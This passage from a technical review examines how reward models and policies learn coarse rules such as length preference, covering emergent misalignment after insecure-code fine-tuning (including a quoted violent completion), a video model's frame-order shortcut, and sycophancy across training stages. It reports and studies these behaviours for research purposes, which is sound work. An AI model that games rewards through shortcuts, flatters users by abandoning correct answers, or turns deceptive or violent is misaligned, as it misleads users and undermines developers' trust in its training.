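On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model only slightly better than chance. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because length still helped to predict the test labels, but the model seems to have learned little from the balanced data. The remaining labels may have been too noisy, or the model may have been unable to find the patterns in them. In a separate test on the original data, a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than the smaller one.

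On Stack, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy stayed well above chance. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on the original reward model. So the Stack labels must have contained useful information beyond length that the original reward model had not fully used.

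On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the imbalance in the labels can't have been the only cause. The reward model may have learned in pretraining to associate length with quality, or it may have learned a feature such as detail, which is useful in itself but correlates with length in new answers.

Balancing is an imperfect test because it can create a bias. In the 1,000 pairs, the longer answer wins 740 times and the shorter one 260 times. If a developer keeps all 260 pairs in which the shorter answer wins and a random 260 of the others, the best-fitting model still gives correctness an advantage of 2.20 but now gives length an advantage of −1.05. The original judges did not care about length, yet the balanced data would teach the model to penalise it. A correlation near zero is therefore not always the right target.

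Singhal and colleagues also tried adding pairs instead of removing them. They took a response that had lost its original comparison and paired it with a winning response to a different prompt, labelling the relevant response as preferred. With 25% more data from these pairs, accuracy on WebGPT was 62.5% and the correlation with length fell to 0.35. The original labels had not changed, so the first reward model had relied on length more than its accuracy required, which suggests that the learner was at fault.

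### Evidence that the learner is coarse

DPO has a further reason to favour length. Its implicit reward, leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt, is a sum over the tokens in the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. On responses that the policy itself generates, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The total therefore tends to grow with length. If each term averages 0.01, a 100-token response has a total of $1\beta$ and a 300-token response has a total of $3\beta$. Responses from other sources can have terms that are negative on average.

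*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes results by Park and colleagues that fit this explanation. DPO's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on its training data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. When they added a length penalty to the training objective, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward in 11 of 12 settings. Part of this correlation would appear even with perfectly neutral labels, so it does not by itself show that the policy has learned to write longer answers.

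Ordinary reward models have no such sum, but recent ones still favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.37, including in models trained to avoid length bias. Better labels or balanced data may have reduced the preference in these models without removing it. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, if the longer answers were better.

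The learner also includes the pretrained model that developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier comparison of two models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version forms of "Love".

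Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before any reward training. Reward models trained on identical labels can therefore differ, because each starts with the associations of its pretrained model. The study concerned values, but a reward model could inherit an association between length and quality in the same way.

### When the intended factors can be recovered

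Whether a better learner could solve the problem depends on how much information the labels contain. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, October 2025) gives theorems on when a learner can separate intended factors from spurious ones. The theorems assume that hidden factors of both kinds determine each prompt and response. A group of factors is identifiable if any model that fits the data exactly must recover the same information about the group, though perhaps in a different form.

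Their first theorem covers cases where developers can measure a proxy for the spurious factors, such as length. The intended factors must be statistically independent of the proxy, while the probability of any event that depends on the spurious factors must change with it. The proof is by contradiction. The learner looks for factors whose distribution does not change with length. If the factors it found contained any trace of a spurious factor, the probability of some event involving them would change with length, and so would their distribution.

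The independence assumption is restrictive. In the 1,000 pairs, correct answers are usually longer, so correctness is not independent of length and would count as spurious under this definition. Thoroughness would also count as spurious, for the same reason.

A second theorem applies even when developers don't know the spurious factors. It uses several human labellers and assumes that each one's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. The labellers must vary enough in how they weigh the factors, and the factors must vary enough across responses. The learner can then recover the factors all the labellers share. For example, if one labeller uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the learner recovers factors 3 and 4.

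These shared factors are the intended ones only if every labeller uses all the intended factors and no spurious factor influences every labeller. If every labeller favours longer answers, nothing in the labels distinguishes length from a real part of quality. The theorem also requires knowing which labeller made each choice, information that developers lose if they pool the labels.

Ng and colleagues tested only the case with a known spurious factor. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct responses in the training data, then varied how often it accompanied correct responses in the test data. On the worst test set, accuracy fell to 47% for an ordinary reward model and 63% for their method. Both learned from the same labels, so the labels contained information that the ordinary model failed to use. But the experiment used small language models and a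 single artificial phrase, and the researchers had to specify which spurious factor the method should remove.

On this evidence, the labels and the learner are both partly at fault. Labels determine whether a reward model favours long or short answers, and a learner that has only those labels cannot correct a bias that all the labellers share. The Stack results and the random-pairing test show that ordinary training can also make a reward model rely on length more than the labels require.

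### Why longer training may not help

If a reward model refines its rules slowly, training it for longer on the same data is risky, given the collapse on a second pass reported in *Command A*. Its developer, Cohere, instead trained the reward model in two stages. The first used about 4 million lower-quality examples, which a group of other reward models had relabelled, and the model saw each example once. The second used about 350,000 high-quality examples and a much lower learning rate.

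The second stage used graded labels, with a target probability of 0.999 for a clear preference and 0.5 for a clear tie. A target of 0.5 trains the model to give both responses the same score. Ties between responses of different lengths would therefore discourage the model from scoring by length, although Cohere does not discuss this effect.

The procedure moves from broad data to more carefully prepared data, but Cohere does not compare it with training on both kinds together or in the opposite order. The high final score of 92.7% on RewardBench, a public test, therefore doesn't show that the order mattered. The first stage could also have taught the model a coarse rule if the reward models that labelled its data shared that rule.

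Repeated data does not always cause a collapse. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy had not fallen much after five epochs. Cohere gives no training curves, so it is hard to say whether the models, data or training settings explain the difference. Neither group reported whether extra passes improved performance on conflict pairs.

### What checkpoints have shown so far

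Little published work from 2025 or 2026 follows what a reward model has learned from one checkpoint to the next. Christian and colleagues come closest, having trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings while varying the source and amount of preference data. They tracked the difference in values between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models during training and describe it as surprisingly durable, which supports the view that early associations persist. But these associations existed before reward training began, so the result does not show whether a proxy learned from the preference pairs would also persist.

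Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *DynaCF* that a reward model's sensitivity to surface features before training did not predict well which pairs would cause trouble later. This suggests that some of the sensitivity develops during training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the internal features of a language-model policy as it trained on mathematics problems. The researchers selected features whose average activity closely followed the reward during training. Most of those that became stronger responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, headings or the boundaries between steps of reasoning. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. The researchers conclude that a short period of reinforcement learning mainly makes the model's answers easier to extract.

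This fits the idea that models learn surface patterns early, but the model was a policy that did not learn from preference pairs. The method also favours features that change steadily, because any steady change will correlate with a steadily rising reward. It could miss a feature for sound reasoning if that feature appeared late in training.

### An experiment that would settle the order

A direct test would train a reward model on pairs for which researchers know both the correct answer and the length. They would save checkpoints frequently from the first updates, because most of the relevant learning may happen in the first epoch. Every training pair would be new, to keep memorising from affecting the results.

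At each checkpoint, the researchers would test the model on held-out conflict pairs and on counterfactual pairs in which one answer has extra words but no extra content. They would also include kinds of prompt that never appeared in training. The three views predict different results:

| | Accuracy on conflict pairs | Score advantage for extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Falls below 50%, then rises | Rises, then falls |
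| Persistence | Falls below 50% and stays there | Rises, then levels off |
| Broadening | Does not recover | Keeps growing on new kinds of prompt after training accuracy has levelled off |

With 1,000 conflict pairs, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points, so a dip to 38%, like the one in the earlier simulation, would be easy to detect.

The researchers would then repeat the experiment with different labels. In one version, the labels would favour correct answers equally often whether they were long or short, so a lasting preference for length would have to come from the learner. In another, the labels would favour length on some conflict pairs, to measure how much bias the learner adds to the bias in the labels. In a third, correct answers would usually be shorter. If the model took longer to learn "shorter is better" than "longer is better", it probably started with a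 preference for length from pretraining.

A final version would make correctness easier to detect than length, for example with obvious errors and small differences in length. If the model then learned correctness first, the order would depend on how easily it can detect each feature, as Im and Li's results suggest. If it still learned length first, that explanation would be in doubt.

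## Whether further training narrows or widens what a policy does

Researchers have tracked policies through training more closely than they have tracked reward models, though mostly under supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without preference pairs. These experiments can show whether a broad behaviour spreads or recedes after a policy has learned its training task.

### Insecure code, checkpoint by checkpoint

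Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for widening with supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, the kind of training that first revealed emergent misalignment. They used GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, they also trained a copy of each model on secure code. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples in about 40 steps, and repeated the training with a second random seed.

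Schreiber and Goldstein measured misalignment with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, violence and power seeking. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. In response to a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy.

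GPT-4o became misaligned, with a gap of 2.4 points. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points) became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with one seed. Larger models tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.67), but this depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein then went back through the checkpoints of the seven misaligned runs. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant and calculated how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

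$$\text{task learned} = \frac{s_0 - s_t}{s_0 - s_{\text{end}}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the security score of the code the model writes at step $t$. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs the figure was at least 90%, so stopping early would have avoided the misalignment at little cost. They repeated the analysis with TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The seven runs gave these results:

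| Model | Seed | Misalignment: last safe step | Task learned by then | Untruthfulness: last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% | 12 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% | 3 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% | no decline | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% | 36 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% | no decline | – |
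| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% | 32 | 93% |

OpenAI does not give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained it with 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The rule for choosing the safe checkpoint is biased towards finding a late onset. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training, so one chance non-significant result at a late checkpoint would hide a significant result before it. A real gap can also fail to reach significance. Llama-3.1-70B ended its first run with a gap of 0.99 points and was classed as unaffected because p was 0.051, while Qwen3-235B was classed as misaligned with a gap of 1.02.

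The scores also depend on a model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 100 completions, its agreement with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was moderate and slightly below a conventional threshold for reliability. Schreiber and Goldstein did not use the second judge to repeat the comparison for each model.

### Generalize-First and Solve-Then-Generalize

Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns, based on the TruthfulQA results. In Solve-Then-Generalize learning, the model masters the narrow task first, and the broader behaviour appears only with further training. In Generalize-First learning, the two develop together from the start. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that in the second pattern the model learns something general, such as "be deceptive", and writes insecure code as a special case of it.

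Truthfulness declined in 13 runs, including eight that showed no significant misalignment on the unfinished sentences. Eleven of the 13 followed the Solve-Then-Generalize pattern, and their models had learned 99% of the task on average by the last safe checkpoint. The other two runs were Generalize-First, and early stopping could not help in either. By the last safe checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 6% of the task, and Llama-3.1-70B, which reached that checkpoint at step 12, had learned none of it.

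The pattern varies with the seed and the behaviour, even within one model. With the other seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base stayed truthful until step 20, by which time it had learned the whole task, and Llama-3.1-70B stayed truthful until step 32. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that lost truthfulness after step 3 showed no significant misalignment on the unfinished sentences until after step 36. With only two seeds, it is hard to say how often each pattern would occur.

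Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied the order of such changes in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in style and persona peaked first and alignment declined last, about 97% of the way through training. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, which suggests that a test of alignment alone would miss most of what fine-tuning changes. The safe checkpoints in Schreiber and Goldstein's own study came earlier, about halfway through training on average, but in both studies misalignment came after other changes.

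### Where early stopping fails

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and the misalignment came early. At the last safe checkpoint, the training loss had gone through an average of only 39% of its total drop. No model reached 90% of that drop before misalignment appeared, and one had no safe checkpoint.

Much of this difference probably comes from how close the training task is to the test. Reckless medical advice already shows disregard for people's safety, which several categories of the unfinished sentences measure. A model that learns the task will therefore do badly on those sentences even if what it learned has not generalised far. TruthfulQA is further from the task, and the medical results on it looked more like the coding results. Truthfulness declined in seven of the 12 models, and in four of those seven, at least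 90% of the fall in loss had occurred by the last safe checkpoint.

Early stopping may also hide a broad tendency without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% of the copy trained on secure code than to the 74% of the fully trained one. For Qwen3-235B, three such prompts produced misaligned answers 43–48% of the time after early stopping, compared with 52–53% after full training and 21–27% after training on secure code. Most of the broader tendency had therefore formed in Qwen3-235B before it affected ordinary answers. In OpenAI's persona experiments, the toxic-persona feature also became more active in some models whose misalignment score was still zero.

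The idea that misalignment comes after the task also depends on how researchers measure learning. Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss and found that it usually rose in proportion to the logarithm of the loss as the loss fell. The invented model of insecure code, described with the third view, has the same property. Let $L$ be its loss on coding prompts, meaning the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad response in the training data. Once $L$ is small, the log-odds of a bad response on other prompts are approximately

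$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{L} - 2.5$$

Each tenfold fall in the loss adds 1.15 to the log-odds of a bad response on non-coding prompts. When the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.001, bad responses rise from 27% to 72% on these prompts, but only from 95% to 99.9% on coding prompts. Judged by task score, learning would therefore look almost finished before most of the spread to other prompts, although both would progress steadily with the logarithm of the loss. Early stopping works in such a model because the last stage of training increases confidence but adds little skill.

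Surface features of the data can also distort how a model's behaviour appears to change during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A sudden improvement in behaviour may therefore reflect the form of the new answers rather than a lasting change in the rule the model follows.

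### A visual shortcut under reinforcement learning

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, followed a coarse rule that formed and then weakened. Xu trained Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and no preference pairs. A model can earn this reward by guessing from the wording of the question or from single frames, without following the order of events.

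To measure how often the model ignored frame order, Xu shuffled the frames of each test video and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. When training did not penalise this shortcut, the rate was about 75–78% until step 16, then rose sharply until step 24 and levelled off at 91%. A second seed produced nearly the same curve. The model was therefore already ignoring frame order on most questions before the rise.

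Xu then subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. With $\lambda = 1$, the rate first rose to about 89%, almost as high as without the penalty, and later fell to 67%. With $\lambda = 2$, it fell earlier and levelled off at 48%.

The fall is only partly refinement. Combining the accuracy that Xu reports with the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged gives this breakdown:

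| Penalty $\lambda$ | Correct, and changed by shuffling | Correct, and unchanged by shuffling | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 78% | 18% |
| 1 | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 45% |

With $\lambda = 1$, correct answers that depended on frame order rose by 10 points, while wrong answers rose by 21. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the accuracy, so removing it exposed questions the model could not answer properly. Another possible cause is the reward. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 if it is correct and changes when the video is shuffled, 0.1 if it is wrong, and $1-\lambda$ if it is correct but stays the same. With $\lambda = 1$ or more, a model that cannot use frame order therefore earns more by answering wrongly than by giving the correct answer for both the original and shuffled videos. The penalty also applies to questions whose answers do not depend on frame order.

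Xu also took checkpoints of the unpenalised model and trained each for 50 more steps with $\lambda = 1$. The rate of unchanged answers fell to 60% for checkpoints from before the sharp rise, but ended at 74–78% for those from during it and 78–88% for those from after it. Xu concludes that a correction works best before the shortcut has settled. However, 50 steps may have been too few for the late corrections, because in the earlier 150-step run with $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut formed despite the penalty and took longer to reverse. The results also come from one model and one penalty design, so they are stronger evidence that a shortcut can be reversed than that late corrections fail.

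### Features that settle and features that keep changing

The video model changed late in training because the reward still favoured a change. Supervised and reinforcement learning may also differ in how long a model's internal features keep changing. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same Qwen models on identical mathematics data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate a teacher model's complete solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers.

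To compare the models, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder that describes the activity of two models with one shared set of features. For each feature $k$ they calculated

$$\text{NRN}_k = \frac{\|W_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|W_k^{\text{base}}\| + \|W_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

where $\|W_k\|$ measures how much the feature contributes to reconstructing the activity of each model. A value of 0.5 means that the original and trained models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model. They saved five checkpoints in each run and compared the 50 features with the highest values.

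Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the top features appeared early and stayed at the top. Under reinforcement learning, adjacent checkpoints shared almost no top features until late in training. The supervised model also lost more of its ability outside mathematics. On a common-sense test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

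If early features persist, a coarse rule may have less opportunity to change during supervised fine-tuning. But comparing checkpoints is less reliable than comparing final scores. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they acknowledge that separately trained crosscoders can learn different features. Reinforcement learning also produced few features that were strongly specific to the trained model. Its top 50 features would therefore include many with similar values, and small random differences could change their ranking. Either refining or broadening a rule could also change the set of features, so the change doesn't show which is happening.

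### Goblins in successive models

OpenAI's goblin case shows how a habit can spread through a series of deployed models. OpenAI had rewarded creature words only under the Nerdy personality, but they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion.

Multiplying the rate of a rare word by a given factor adds the same amount to its log-odds, whatever the original rate. In the invented model of insecure code, equal proportional growth would therefore occur if training increased only the general tendency $a$ and left the context-specific tendency $n$ unchanged. If use of "goblin" tripled both inside and outside the Nerdy personality, the word would remain just as concentrated in Nerdy responses. The model would have kept its existing distinction between the two contexts but learned nothing new about where the reward applied.

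The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used them more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits.

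OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded model produces creature words, developers reuse some of its responses as training data, and the next model becomes more likely to produce the same words. OpenAI does not separate the effect of this reuse from the direct effect of the reward. To break the loop, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction not to use them in Codex, its coding tool.

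A broad trait may not be as easy to filter out of training data as a distinctive word. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly badly. It analyses traits that Gemini acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date.

### Values between supervised and preference training

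The goblin habit moved from a reward into supervised data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the more common order, in which preference training follows supervised fine-tuning. They trained four Llama and Qwen models and saved checkpoints throughout both stages. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or remain neutral on the topic.

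Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

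Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, as well as DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't use a reference policy. They describe the further changes in stance on two widely used preference datasets as minimal. That is slightly too strong, since SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27 on one of the datasets, but many of the changes were much smaller. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually differed in style rather than stance, so the labels provided little training signal for changing stance.

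To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favoured support, DPO increased the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO increased it by 0.15, while PPO barely changed it. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the model rarely opposed immigration after supervised fine-tuning. PPO changed the model more when its KL penalty was weaker.

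Early stances therefore persisted partly because the preference data did not contradict them, as the second view predicts. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in a deployed model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

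### Sycophancy and a lost distinction

Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, because people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence for this as mostly observational. Earlier studies often could not establish whether an increase in sycophancy came from the learned reward, the optimisation method or their combination.

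In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. Three tests recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it agreed with a user's opinions, and how far it protected a user's self-image when giving advice. Preference training increased the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Across all nine, the average increase was only 0.3 points.

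Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, had much larger effects, but they went in different directions. In all three models, it raised the self-image score by 27 to 35 points and lowered the rate at which they abandoned correct answers by 8 to 18 points. Sycophancy therefore does not behave like a single coarse rule that grows or shrinks as a whole.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that the rate of changed answers combines two things: how strongly a user's claim influences the model, and how firmly the model held its answer before. They measured firmness on multiple-choice questions as the model's lead for its own answer $\hat a$ over the suggested answer $x$:

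$$\text{gap}_0 = \ln p_0(\hat a) - \ln p_0(x)$$

Let $p_0$ be the model's probability for an answer before the user makes a claim, and let the gap be $\ln p_0$ for the model's own answer minus $\ln p_0$ for the answer the user suggests. The "push" of a claim is the amount by which it reduces the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, so the gap is 2.1. A push of 3 would reverse its preference. If training changes these probabilities to 96% and 1%, the gap becomes 4.6, and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model then looks less sycophantic, although the claim still reduces the gap by the same amount.

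Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 checkpoints from five series of models. Before post-training, the models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source, so they had learned this distinction in pretraining. But they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than the model it started from, at every level of firmness. Two of the post-trained models had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so the habit can appear before a model is trained on any preference pairs.

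When the user objected and suggested another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. This resembles following a coarse rule such as "give way when the user disagrees". A model that treated the objection as evidence would usually abandon loosely held answers more often.

The two studies got different results for models before post-training. Yang and colleagues found that these models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than after supervised fine-tuning, whereas Yao and colleagues found that they rarely gave way. Yang and colleagues used written answers and increasingly forceful arguments, while Yao and colleagues measured the probability the models gave each option after a fixed objection. Yao and colleagues also cite work by Blank and colleagues in which giving way increased mainly during preference training.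 It is therefore still unclear at which stage of training this habit develops.

### Why the order differs

The video model showed the clearest fall in a broad habit, and it was trained with a reward that penalised that habit. By contrast, the insecure-code data did not discourage violence or deception elsewhere, and the Nerdy reward did not discourage creature words in other contexts. Similarly, in the values study, DPO changed stances most when the preference pairs contrasted them. In these cases, the amount of training mattered less than whether the data or reward separated the intended behaviour from the broader one.

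Whether a model learns a task before its side effects appear seems to depend partly on how similar the two are. Writing insecure code has little in common with threatening violence, and most models learned the coding task first. Giving reckless medical advice is much closer to a general disregard for safety, so the two developed together. The goblin habit involved the same words in every context, which may explain why it grew at similar rates with and without the Nerdy instructions.

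The starting model and the training method also matter. The video model ignored frame order on most questions before its shortcut grew, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency. Supervised fine-tuning can introduce a response the model would rarely produce by itself, while reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces. Chance also plays a part, since changing only the seed moved two of Schreiber and Goldstein's models from one pattern to the other.

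### The missing measurement

None of these studies followed a policy through preference training while testing whether it learned to separate cases that the intended rule treats differently. Bhatia and colleagues had checkpoints from during preference training but measured average stances. Yang and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, tested models only at the ends of training stages. The other experiments did not use preference pairs.

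Disagreement with a user would be a suitable test. A policy should change its answer when the user's objection is right and keep it when the objection is wrong. Let $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ be the rates at which it changes its answer in these two situations. The difference in log-odds measures how well it separates them:

$$D = \ln\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{1-p_{\text{right}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{1-p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

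If $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ both rise from 30% to 60%, the policy gives way more often but $D$ stays at zero. If $p_{\text{right}}$ instead rises to 60% while $p_{\text{wrong}}$ falls to 20%, $D$ rises to 1.8, which is refinement.

SycEval, the test of abandoned answers that Yang and colleagues used, distinguishes changes towards a correct answer from changes away from one. They concentrated on the second kind and did not test checkpoints within the preference stage. A fuller experiment would measure both kinds at frequent checkpoints during DPO and RLHF. It would also compare ordinary preference data with data that include many conflict pairs, in which the user is wrong and the preferred response politely disagrees. If $D$ rose only with the added conflict pairs, the ordinary data would be what limits refinement. If $D$ stayed near zero even with those pairs, the more likely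 cause would be the policy's earlier habits or the training method.

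## How over-generalisation is detected

Under the three views, a coarse rule becomes visible at different times. If a model learns the rule early, developers could find it at an early checkpoint, before a policy exploits it. If the rule broadens late in training, a model can pass an earlier test and over-generalise afterwards. Developers usually check accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which reveals little in either case.

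### Why held-out accuracy misses coarse rules

Held-out data usually contain as few conflict pairs as the training data. Suppose conflict pairs make up 2% of a test set, and a model with the intended rule gets 90% of them right while a model with a coarse rule gets 10% right. If both get 90% of the other pairs right, their overall accuracies are 90% and 88.4%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point, so developers could easily mistake this gap for chance.

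Public benchmarks can have the same problem. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, are already close to the maximum. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often has the final result in a box, while the rejected answer has it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore choose correctly from the format alone.

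Developers can search for coarse rules more directly, but the simplest methods require them to suspect a particular attribute beforehand.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that differ in one attribute only. To test a reward model, researchers prepare each of $n$ responses in a version with the attribute, $y_i^{1}$, and a version without it, $y_i^{0}$. The average effect of the attribute is

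$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{1}) - r(x_i,y_i^{0})\big]$$

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. The extra clause changed the score by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for correctness. A proper test would average such differences over many answers.

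Researchers also need to compare the effect across kinds of prompt, because the average can hide a coarse rule. Suppose one model adds 0.4 to the score for extra detail, both on requests for an explanation and on requests for a one-word answer, while another adds 0.8 on the first kind of request and nothing on the second. With equal numbers of each request, both models have an average effect of 0.4, but the first model treats alike two cases that the intended rule separates.

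A harder problem is that a rewrite usually changes more than one thing. A language model asked to shorten an answer may also correct its spelling or alter its tone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method called RATE that corrects for this by rewriting responses twice. Suppose a long answer scores 3.0, a shortened version scores 2.2, and a version lengthened again from the short one scores 2.6. Comparing the original with the short version puts the effect of length at 0.8. Comparing the two rewrites puts it at 0.4, because both contain the side effects of rewriting, which cancel out. The correction works only if those side effects are similar in both directions, and it cannot separate attributes that tend to change together, such as length and amount of detail.

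OpenAI's goblin investigation compared existing outputs on the same task, with and without creature words, instead of rewriting outputs. But existing outputs can also differ in other ways.

### RM-Bench and control for style

RM-Bench, the source of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores quoted earlier, applies the same idea to style. In most of its pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so a reward model cannot score well by recognising a stronger author. For chat questions, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. The safety questions include harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

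Each response comes in three styles (1 is short, 2 is detailed, 3 is detailed with Markdown formatting), so every prompt gives nine comparisons. If $A_{ij}$ is the accuracy when the correct response has style $i$ and the incorrect one has style $j$, then

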